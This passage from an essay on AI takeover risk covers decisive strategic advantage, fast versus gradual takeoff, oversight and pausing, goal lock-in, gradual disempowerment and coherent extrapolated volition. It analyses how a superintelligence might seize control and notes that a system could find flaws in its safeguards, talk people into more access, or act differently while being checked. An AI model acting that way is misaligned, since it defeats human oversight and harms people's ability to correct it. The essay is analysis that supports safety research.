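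To overcome a large disadvantage, a superintelligence would need to know which mistakes people make, as well as the best plan. It could learn a lot about those mistakes from what people have written. But Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games against people by December 2025, and a superintelligence couldn't rehearse a conflict with humanity that many times.

### Where the comparison breaks down

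Chess is an imperfect model of a contest between people and a superintelligence. Its rules are fixed, and players must take turns and cannot build new pieces or win over their opponent's. These limits help the human, because outside chess a superintelligence could earn money, recruit helpers and act many times while people were still deciding what to do. But it would also lose some advantages that chess gives a machine. It would not start with complete knowledge of the situation, and people would not have to keep playing if they could turn it off.

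Skill also transfers imperfectly from one contest to another. Blass (2025) doubted that the best player in normal chess would also be the best in one-minute games against the chess engine Leela playing without its queen, because he regards slow and very fast chess as different games. If skill transfers imperfectly even between two forms of chess, it's hard to be confident that a ranking by ability in science or programming would hold in a struggle for control.

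Kaufman's 2026 prize, $300 for a plus score, also excluded anyone suspected of using a chess program. An ordinary grandmaster with an extra knight and a copy of Stockfish would be almost impossible to beat. People facing a superintelligence would probably have help from other AI systems, which might be nearly as good as the one they faced. Whether a stronger optimiser would win control therefore depends heavily on how far ahead a single system could get.

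### A decisive lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. Whether a project could gain one depends on how far ahead it starts and how fast the technology is improving.

For example, suppose two projects are six months apart and both systems double in ability at the same regular rate. If ability doubles every five years, the leader is only 7 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64, and if it doubles every week, by a factor of about 67 million. The gap in time is the same in each case. ("Ability" is a single number here only for the sake of the arithmetic.)

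Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

By "optimisation power" he means the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, which is different from the score in bits. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists further improvement. If the system does the research itself, the effort grows with its ability, so its ability grows exponentially as long as recalcitrance stays constant. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, it cancels out the growing effort, and the system improves by the same amount each year.

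Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the rise would be very fast, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Evolution improved animal brains for hundreds of millions of years, but the way evolution worked stayed much the same. Human scientists have improved almost everything except their own brains. But each time an AI improved its own design, it would also become better at making the next improvement.

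He compared this to a nuclear reactor. In the first one, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to about 1.0006 further neutrons, and the reaction grew. Had the average been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. The same arithmetic applies to self-improvement. If each gain leads to another that is 90 per cent as large, the gains total only ten times the first. If each is 10 per cent larger than the last, the gain after fifty rounds is more than a hundred times the first. Yudkowsky thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if returns diminished at exactly the rate needed for smooth progress.

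The arithmetic leaves out how long each round takes. A system that only has to rewrite its software might finish a round in hours, but one that needs a new generation of chips has to wait for a factory to make them. The ratio can also change from round to round, since the easiest improvements tend to come first.

Yudkowsky's other main argument compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are a few times larger and have the same basic design, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. He took this as evidence that a modest change in design can enormously change what a mind can do. The comparison is suggestive, but much of the difference comes from knowledge that people have accumulated and shared over thousands of years. A human raised alone in a forest wouldn't build a city either. Hanson's reply starts from the role of this shared knowledge.

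### Gains that spread

Hanson accepted that machines could make growth much faster. He pointed out that the world economy had sped up enormously twice before, with farming and with industry. Farming economies took about a thousand years to double, while the industrial economy takes about fifteen. He thought another such change might cut this to a month or less.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where the growth would happen. Hanson expected it across a whole economy of firms that buy from, copy and compete with one another, whereas Yudkowsky thought it could happen inside a single project. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that made tools for its own use, used them to make better tools, and so overtook everyone else. Investors would be right to doubt such a plan, because most of what any company needs comes from outside it. Douglas Engelbart, who pioneered the computer mouse and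 on-screen editing in the 1960s, had similarly hoped to build tools that would help his team build better tools. His laboratory never overtook everyone else in this way, although his ideas changed the world.

A project gains more from speeding up its own research if it makes more of the discoveries it depends on. If it makes 1 per cent of them and gets the rest from others, doubling its research speed makes overall progress only 1 per cent faster. If it makes half of them, the same doubling makes progress 50 per cent faster. Hanson thought intelligence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge, so no single project could supply a large share. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights about how minds work. He also expected that AI systems with different designs could not easily use one another's improvements.

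Leela's history supports each of them on a different point. The program began with only the rules and had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself by June 2024. It didn't need centuries of human chess knowledge, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have expected. But its method came from AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind built. DeepMind did not keep its lead, because others copied the method and gave away a program that now beats grandmasters on home computers. Chess programs are much easier to copy than an entire AI industry, though, and DeepMind had published its method. A project that expected its lead to give it control of the world would have more reason to keep its methods secret.

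If Hanson is right, the four-step claim is less likely to be true of any one system, because many other systems would be strong enough to resist that one. People could still lose their influence over the future, because the other systems' goals might also differ from what people want.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether great enough intelligence would bring control with it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power over the environment. They argue that humans became powerful through tools rather than raw intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but they can now change the climate. On this view, a machine could be cleverer than any human and still have little power if people didn't give it the tools.

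Control depends on engineering as well as on the system's goals. Proposed safeguards include monitoring, audits, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and "least privilege", a rule in computer security that a program should get only the access it needs for its task. Under that rule, for example, a system that schedules deliveries would not be able to move money.

Narayanan also stresses in his slides that a capable model is far from a useful product. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. If organisations take years to work out how to use a new model, people have that long to notice what goes wrong, which is like giving the human player two hours instead of five minutes.

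Optimisation power is measured by what a system achieves, so defining a superintelligence by it already includes the tools the system has. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is a reason not to confuse this meaning with reasoning ability. High scores on reasoning tests do not show that a system is a superintelligence in this sense.

A weakness in their position is that they leave aside the case that worries people most. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, points out that their account of how people and AI would divide work does not apply to "superintelligent" AI, which they "view as incoherent as usually conceptualized". If a system could use its intelligence to design new tools, find flaws in its safeguards or talk people into giving it more access, then intelligence would be a way of getting power.

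This reply is correct about the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its speed. Turning ideas into power takes materials, experiments and other people's cooperation. A system that starts with a bank account and thousands of computers can get these far more easily than one that can only answer questions. It also might not have to take anything. Companies have a reason to give a useful system more access, because each extra permission lets it do more of the work. The risk is that people can no longer withdraw that access without harming themselves, which is how humans lose their leverage in Mohseni's account.

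### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Some things may be impossible to foresee, however powerful a superintelligence becomes. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow into large ones. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that this limits what any mind can predict, because measurements can never be perfectly precise. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can make it large enough to see surprisingly quickly.

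*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a pinball that rolls down a sloping table and bounces off round disks. Because the disks are curved, a small difference in where the ball hits one noticeably changes the angle at which it leaves, and the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with every bounce.

Suppose an observer knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre. The uncertainty grows fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces it is about 244 million times larger, or 2.4 centimetres. That is roughly the size of a disk, so the observer can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

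Someone who can measure only to the nearest millimetre reaches the same point after 2 bounces. Measuring ten million times more precisely extends the forecast by just ten bounces. A faster computer doesn't help once the calculation is exact, because measurement limits the forecast.

A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* concluded that struggles for power are so uncertain that an intelligence advantage only shows up "on average over a very long time", so it might not settle a single contest. If the cleverer side had a 55 per cent chance of winning each contest, it would do little better than a coin toss in a single one, but it would win the majority of 101 separate contests about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost always. The value of an intelligence advantage therefore depends heavily on whether a conflict would be decided by one event or by many small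 ones. A superintelligence might also be able to wait for a contest in which luck mattered less.

### Steering without predicting

Pinball players watch the ball and hit it with a flipper when it comes within reach, rather than predicting twelve bounces ahead. Suppose a device could measure the ball's position to the nearest millimetre after each bounce and nudge it back on course. The uncertainty would grow to 5 millimetres before the next bounce, but a new measurement would bring it back to 1, so the thousandth bounce would be no harder to control than the first.

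This takes little information. A fivefold increase is about 2.3 bits, so by Touchette and Lloyd's limit a controller has to gather at least that much per bounce to keep up. It is harder to nudge the ball every time, because the flippers on a real table are at the bottom and a player can do very little while the ball is among the disks. A controller that uses feedback needs less foresight, but it needs more sensors, more ways to intervene, and enough speed to use them in time.

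As an example, the commenter who doubted the value of intelligence in a single contest suggested that even an extremely clever forecaster might need more resources to predict the weather a year ahead than to control it over the entire planet. Both would be enormous undertakings, but a controller could correct its mistakes along the way.

A planner can also avoid relying on unpredictable things. In the comments under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader of AI Impacts' argument wrote that a sensible person would ask a trustworthy AI for plans that don't depend on unpredictable things, rather than ask it to predict them. For example, someone with a roof can stay dry next spring without a forecast. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, for example with the weather, but denies that these limits would stop it from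 outsmarting humanity and taking over.

That denial seems right but incomplete. Chaos rules out a takeover in which a system works out a long chain of events from a few early moves and then lets them happen. It does not rule out a takeover by a system that watches events and adjusts, but such a system would have to keep acting, which gives people more chances to notice it and interfere.

### Stopping a system in time

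Human oversight is also a form of feedback, in which people check what an AI system is doing and correct it. Its success depends on how much a problem grows between checks. If an unwanted process doubles every day, weekly checks let it grow 128-fold before anyone responds, while hourly checks let it grow by only about 3 per cent. Oversight also has a difficulty that pinball lacks, because an AI system that understood the checks might behave differently while it was being checked.

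Suppose developers discover that an AI system has been acting against their intentions, and they stop training it. The system was capable enough to do something they didn't want, but the developers still controlled the computers, so their decision prevailed. In the terms of the railway junction, this is a case where changing what the humans want would change the outcome, because the training would have continued if they had wanted it to.

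The same case provides much less evidence about a stronger system. Developers can only stop behaviour they notice, so the known cases leave out any they missed. The case also doesn't establish that the system had a lasting goal, since a badly designed task or a series of errors could produce the same behaviour. And if the developers resume training with safeguards that address only the fault they found, a more capable system may fail in a way those safeguards don't cover.

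It also matters who stops the system. A company that halts its own system is acting on its own wishes, which may differ from everyone else's, and its competitors can carry on. A pause can protect people's say over the future only if those who want it have both the authority to order it and access to the machines before the system becomes too useful to turn off.

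## Whether any single goal would steer the long run

A system that defeated all its rivals would steer the future only if it kept both its power and its goal. One goal might last for as long as there is anyone to pursue it. Several parties might instead continue to share influence, or competition might lead to a result that nobody wanted.

### One power at the top

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) defines a singleton as a world order with only one independent decision-making power at its highest level. A superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage could form one. So could a democratic world government, a dictator, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a widely shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. A singleton can leave most of daily life alone, but it has to prevent any development that would overturn its basic rules.

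No past state has lasted anywhere near long enough to settle the future. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the usual causes of collapse: foreign invasion, the death of rulers, successors with different goals, and soldiers who stop obeying. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A worldwide institution would have no foreign rivals, and AI systems that shared its goal could do all its work without ageing or rebelling. They think such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

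A goal can steer the long run only if the information that specifies it survives. Written rules don't cover every case, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. But an institution could store a whole artificial mind and consult it about new cases. Keeping several copies protects the stored information. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between inspections. If a computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of an error is about 3 in a million, and with five copies it is about 1 in 100 million. The copies have to be far apart, because an earthquake can destroy everything in one building.

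Next, someone has to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goal. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier than the alignment problem AI companies face now, because systems of roughly human ability would be enough and an institution with no rivals could check them using slow, expensive methods.

These systems would also have to keep the goal while they learnt about a changing world. The institution could reset them often, have others supervise them, and start several fresh copies of the original mind to vote on each important decision. If each copy had a one in 100 chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a majority of eleven doing so would be less than one in two billion. But a vote gives no protection against an argument that changes every copy's mind in the same way.

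Finally, the institution has to defend itself. It could keep spare copies of everything around the world, use energy sources that don't depend on sunlight, and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building a rival. It would have no sure defence against a more powerful alien civilisation, and it would eventually run out of usable resources.

### Goals that change under reflection

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and defence are solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals as they learnt. A system represents its goal using its other concepts, so a change in those concepts may change the goal. Suppose an institution has to preserve democracy, and people later learn to copy their minds. The institution then has to decide whether a million copies of one person get a million votes. A stored copy of the mind that originally held the goal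 might never have considered the question, so there may be no earlier answer to restore.

According to Finnveden and colleagues, one sign of drift is that an earlier version of the system would reject the new view after hearing a fair summary of it. Another is that the system's verdict depends on the order in which it hears the arguments. An institution that was very afraid of drift could avoid unsettling ideas, or stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. This would protect its goal but might leave it unable to escape Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues also say that institutions that kept reflecting might all come to behave in much the same way, in which case their original goals would make little difference to the long run.

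Small risks add up over such periods. If an institution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its goal each century, its chance of keeping the goal for a million years is about 1 in 22,000. For a 90 per cent chance, the risk would have to be about 1 in 95,000 per century. But the risk could fall over time, since an institution could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to become more stable. If its risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the total risk over all time would be about 2 per cent.

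Nobody has evidence about which of these patterns a real institution would follow. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky says that one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could be uniquely important is lock-in, the idea that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years.

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what is feasible, and it acknowledges that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could never change. But a superintelligence might want one. If Bostrom is right that most intelligent agents would try to keep their final goals, it would have a reason to build such an institution.

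Even if a superintelligence were unchallenged and its goal held, competition could determine whatever that goal left open. In his reply to Bostrom's essay, Wilson considered a "Sysop", a superintelligence that stops anyone from harming anyone else. He expected meaningful competition to continue under its rule, unless the Sysop separated minds with human-like experience from more efficient minds that lacked it.

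### Keeping a share

If nobody forms a singleton, people might still keep a share of the influence. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) says they would if, for any strategy an AI with other goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size had an analogous strategy that gave them about as much "flexible influence". Money and computers are examples, since their owner can decide later what to use them for.

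Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. The second player therefore can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy himself. Christiano's assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists for people, not that they copy a rival move by move.

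The best argument for the assumption relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly every goal calls for the same means. If that is true, people with good AI advisers can acquire those means as effectively as anyone else. For example, a charity and a cigarette company can put their savings in the same fund and earn the same return.

Suppose people, together with AI systems that serve them, control 60 per cent of the world's resources, and AI systems with other goals control the rest. If both sides invest equally well, people will still hold 60 per cent after total resources have grown a thousandfold, and no one will decide everything.

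Christiano recognises several ways this could fail. People who care less about the long term will have less influence over it. Suppose they use 20 of their 60 units to live well now. He also worries that people will give resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. Suppose they hand over 10 of their remaining 40 units.

| | People | Other AI systems | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
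| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After spending 20 on the present | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| After handing over 10 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% |

If people had wasted the last 10 units instead of handing them over, they would still have had 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent.

In the comments, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes must also respect the user's mistakes, so it will do worse than an AI that just pursues its own goal. Some strategies may also be too subtle for people to understand, let alone steal. Christiano replied that the user would ask the AI to gather resources and keep him in control of them, rather than give it narrow orders such as starting a car company. He said the AI would know as much as its rivals about which resources were worth having. Another reader then distinguished six things that "short-term preferences" could mean, but the discussion remained hard to follow.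 It does show that people have a problem that an AI working for itself doesn't, because they need an AI that understands what they want and leaves them in control.

People may also be unable to copy a threat. Suppose the AI systems with 40 units threaten to ruin everything unless people give them 30 of their 60. If people believe the threat, they do better to hand over the 30 and keep the other 30. But people can't make the same threat in return if everyone knows they would never carry it out.

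Competition can also use up the resources at stake. Suppose another 100 units of territory are unclaimed, and each side wins a share proportional to what it spends on the race. In the standard economic model of such a contest, each side spends 25 units, because beyond that point an extra unit of spending brings in less than a unit of territory. Each side wins 50 units, so people end up with 85 and the AI systems with 65. If they had agreed to split the territory evenly without racing, people would have had 110 and the AI systems 90. The race leaves people with a slightly larger share of the total, but both sides have less.

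### Competition that nobody steers

Bostrom's essay describes how waste of this kind could go much further. He imagines that people can "upload" their minds, so that a computer runs a detailed copy of each person's brain. To save effort, uploads pay specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually to make their personal decisions. Those who prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and very complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work, because love, jokes and games no longer help anyone compete.

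The pressure is strong because uploads can copy themselves. If their numbers doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, after a year there would be 4,096 times as many of them and twice as much income, so the average income would fall to 1/2,048 of what it was. Today people can afford leisure partly because the economy has long grown faster than the population.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways that people who value things besides efficiency could be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's wealth kept shrinking. For example, people might begin with 60 per cent of all resources, but spend enough on enjoying themselves that their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while their rivals' grows by 3 per cent. Their share would fall to 36 per cent after a century and about 1 per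 cent after five centuries. They would then be some 20,000 times richer than at the start, but hardly any of the future would depend on what they want. Bostrom would still call this a disaster because of what people could have done with the resources they don't control.

A patient group could avoid the decline by investing everything now and enjoying itself later. Competition would then favour patience rather than any particular goal, and strategy-stealing would work. But people would have to put off much of what they want for as long as the competition lasted. Bostrom notes that groups who foresee defeat might give up their less productive pursuits before anyone overruns them, so competition could change how people live even if nobody takes anything from them.

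Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this is likely. He argues that if such competition is the default, only a singleton could stop it. One country could tax outsourcing and subsidise a more human way of life, but it would fall behind countries that didn't. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process that doesn't require uploads. Societies serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence societies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

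Firms need workers and make things that those workers will buy. Suppose wages pay for 60 of every 100 euros spent, and automation reduces this to 10. A firm that ignored what workers wanted would have lost most of its market before automation, but only a tenth afterwards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a scenario of this sort to the point where people can't afford what they need to survive. People who owned shares in the machines would still have an income, so the outcome depends heavily on who owns the machines and whether the state protects that ownership.

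The state may have less reason to do so. David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that democracy spread because of competitive pressure rather than moral progress. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger economies and armies. A government that relied on machines for its revenue and its army would lose that motive and could ignore a strike. People would lose the leverage that Mohseni's model gives them, this time against their own government. Elections might continue, but BlueDot Impact, in a summary of the paper, imagines an AI-run bureaucracy that has become too complicated for any elected government to change.

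Culture has also depended on people. Songs and beliefs could spread only through human minds, so those that people found useless or unbearable tended to disappear. This check weakens when AI systems write much of what people read and exchange ideas with one another. Some ideas might then spread by exploiting human weaknesses, and others without any human liking them.

These changes can reinforce one another. People without an income have less political influence, and a government that doesn't need them has less reason to protect their income. As Wiblin says in introducing the interview, people could lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

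Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this account hardly fight back. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Yet people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Even a sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their influence may organise against it long before it does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break of this kind, caused by the approach of advanced AI before the technology arrives. He thinks it could reverse the trend or split it into several futures.

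This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unopposed, but a weaker objection to the mechanism, because people also need leverage to resist. Workers can win a strike while firms still need them, but perhaps not ten years later. A government that fears a general strike might automate faster to protect itself. Bostrom's difficulty also applies here, since a country that limits automation may fall behind its neighbours. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a supportive response to the paper, knows of no good proposed solution and finds all the known options horrible. Keeping human influence may therefore depend on people resisting early and in enough countries at once.

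### To a goal or to a process?

The test for outcome dominance is to change one side's goal at a time and see how much the future changes. If a superintelligence forms a singleton, changing its goal changes the whole future. If several parties each keep a share of the future, changing one party's goal changes only that party's share. Under unchecked competition, changing any one party's goal changes little, because a more efficient competitor replaces any party that stops competing.

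In that last case, a process with no goal in the ordinary sense overrides what humans want. Competition might still count as an optimiser by Yudkowsky's definition, as natural selection does, with an ordering that ranks whatever spreads fastest at the top. But nobody chose that ordering, and people would have nobody to negotiate with about it. The four-step claim would be false, since no superintelligence's goal would determine the future. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips could lose influence just as people could, if it made paperclips while its rivals made more computers.

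People would need to get a singleton's goal right before it took control. Unchecked competition would need a different remedy, because the owners of AI systems would still be competing even if each system had a goal that its owner approved of. They would need an enforceable agreement that covered nearly everyone, which comes close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

A long period of competition could still end with a single goal in control. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state, it will eventually enter one. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the world has a 63 per cent probability of entering such a state within a thousand years, and will almost certainly do so within ten thousand. But a stable state need not have any goal in control. Humans could go extinct, or independent groups could settle space in different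 directions and never be able to coordinate again, so that no single goal could steer them all.

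## When human wishes are themselves the goal

Suppose a superintelligence forms a singleton, and its goal is to give people the future they want. It would have the power to override people but would not use it. It would still have to find out what several billion people want, and it would be able to change what they want.

### Extrapolating a wish

The best-known goal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in the 2004 essay that introduced Fred and his two boxes. The system would model people's minds in enough detail to predict what they would decide after certain improvements. It would then look for decisions on which the improved versions agree. Yudkowsky describes four improvements:

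- They know more, as when Fred learns that the diamond is in box B.
- They think faster or for longer. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The model shows that Fred really hates Steve, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Killing Steve is then not part of his volition.
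- They have grown up further together, because people change one another's minds. How someone would develop alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to what they would want.

No system could predict all this exactly, so any system would have to estimate. Yudkowsky imagines one that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree with some proposition, even if it can't predict what a particular person would think.

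He uses three terms for what can make a volition hard to act on. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow and nobody can narrow this down. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana after getting it but would complain if they didn't get it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree. At a medium distance, the answer would seem obvious to them only after a long education. At a long distance, they couldn't make sense of it.

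Wishes are coherent to the extent that many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong opposition cancels them out. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If the system simply multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10 per cent would have to care more than six times as much to win.

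### Why it takes less agreement to say no

Yudkowsky wanted the system to require more agreement to steer people into a narrow range of futures than to rule such a range out. Ruling a range out takes far less optimisation power. If all futures are equally likely at first, ruling out a thousandth of them takes about 0.0014 bits, while steering into that thousandth takes about 10 bits.

The system also does more damage if it wrongly steers people into a thousandth of the possible futures than if it wrongly rules out a thousandth, because steering them there takes away all the rest.

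In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that".

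But before he published the essay, he had begun to doubt that these rules belonged in the system's initial design. Requiring broad agreement protects people from a bad extrapolation, but it also makes it harder for them to replace the programmers' design with a better one, since even dropping the requirement would take broad agreement. He therefore moved the rules to his description of a world that people might choose to live in, and left open whether the initial design would include them. The initial design may therefore not include the caution that some people find reassuring in the proposal.

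### Wanting and deciding

In a message to the SL4 mailing list on 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI he proposed should treat its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humanity would *decide*. He was correcting another member, Michael Roy Ames, who had described humanity's volition as data that the AI would use to find out what people want and then work out how to provide it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with the goal of satisfying people's wishes could do so by altering people until their wishes were easy to satisfy.

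Suppose the system could make everyone permanently content with a bare room. If its goal were to satisfy wishes, it would rate this outcome highly, because everyone would have what they wanted. If its goal were to do what extrapolated humanity would decide, it would predict that people would refuse, and so would not make the change.

Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). A programmer tells an AI to do what he wants, and the AI values each unit of a thing at 1 if he wants it weakly and 2 if he wants it strongly. He weakly wants X, which is hard to get, and 20 units of it score 20. The AI can score 60 by making him strongly want Y, which might be iron atoms, and supplying 30 units of it.

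He argues that the obvious fixes fail. If the programmer limits how much a strong desire can count, the AI still has a reason to make him want something it can certainly supply. If the programmer forbids the AI to change him at all, it can't talk to him, because conversation changes people. If he forbids particular methods, the AI has a reason to look for others.

Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, the first calculates the sum of 2 and 3. The second calculates what it will display, so whatever it displays is correct. An AI that aims only to make people's wishes match the world is like the second calculator, because it can change their wishes to fit any outcome.

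Basing the goal on what people would decide removes the reward for altering them, but the system then needs a definition of the decision process it is meant to approximate. In his message to the list, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure how to define that process formally.

### Whether humanity has one volition

The proposal also assumes that people's volitions agree on enough to give the system a target. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of CEV, says the system should act where those volitions agree and leave other matters alone. For example, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The system should then stop anything that would turn people into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

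If a method of extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, Arbital would conclude that the method was probably bad. This is sensible for paperclips, but it makes the assumption of a shared volition hard to test, since one can always blame the method when it finds no agreement. Arbital also warns against trying a dozen methods until one gives an acceptable answer, because that one would probably just be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

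Many important questions fall between the paperclip and pizza examples. Suppose humanity can settle space, stay on Earth or move into simulated worlds, and three groups of equal size rank these options differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Space | Earth | Simulations |
| Group 2 | Earth | Simulations | Space |
| Group 3 | Simulations | Space | Earth |

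Suppose two thirds of people prefer a future in space to one on Earth, two thirds prefer Earth to simulations, and two thirds prefer simulations to space. Each person's preferences can be consistent while the majority's go round in a circle, as the mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. The strength of people's preferences could break the circle, but a superintelligence would need a common scale to measure it, and there is no agreed way to construct one.

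A clear majority could also produce a frightening outcome. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of people cared about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. They might even exclude the 20 per cent from having any say. He called this "a real possibility" but would not write a bill of rights into the initial design, because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world themselves.

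Giving minorities more power creates another danger. Arbital suggests that people with strong views could gain influence through Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which representatives of different views bargain with each other. According to a note added in 2023, Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in the original version, where a randomly chosen representative becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer. Everyone else rates a good future at 1, an empty one at 0 and the future this minority wants at −100. If bargaining fails, everyone else can expect at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. This is worse than an empty future, so they would do better to give the minority all the resources in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in the note and added that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly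 including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

A single person's wishes can also be inconsistent. In an example from Arbital, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, serve whichever one the person would enjoy most, or explain the inconsistency and ask again. These methods are all reasonable but may lead to different pizzas, so when wishes are inconsistent, the outcome depends partly on the method chosen.

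Other wishes don't exist yet, and Yudkowsky says that where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not made, the system should leave the options open. But this doesn't help with infants, whose psychology at six months may contain no wish to become an ordinary adult. Extrapolating that psychology alone might produce something like a very clever infant. For this and other reasons, he preferred to start from humanity's collective volition. A collective system could later give everyone a separate say, but a system that began with separate volitions could not correct its rules for how they interact.

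### Goertzel's alternative

A few months before Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed giving a superintelligence a more abstract goal. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) starts with maximising happiness, but worries that this might lead to a universe containing only one unending wave of pleasure. He therefore adds growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Happiness and growth together might still favour replacing people with happier and more productive minds, so he also adds choice. He calls the result Voluntary Joyous Growth.

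Goertzel was partly responding to Yudkowsky's earlier idea that AI should have "humane" values, meaning the values people wish they had. He doubted the idea was well defined, since those values might depend on how one combined different people's wishes. He also thought most people would include belief in God among the good parts of human nature, though he considered such belief ethically undesirable. He didn't think asking what people would want if they were wiser would solve the problem, because it requires a standard of wisdom that doesn't come from what people are or wish they were.

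CEV partly answers this, because people who knew more might drop some of their present beliefs. Yudkowsky would base the standard of wisdom on what people would count as wise if they knew more and thought faster. But before the first extrapolation, someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standard.

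Goertzel's goal does not require finding a joint human volition, but it gives people less protection. Choice is only one of its three values, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets. When two beings' choices conflict, his principle favours the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. People could therefore lose most conflicts with a machine that grows much faster than they do. He considered putting choice first and using happiness and growth only to settle conflicts, but disliked the idea that minds might then choose to be unhappy and stop growing forever. The system's goal would override the wish of anyone who wanted that.

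### When a system can change what people want

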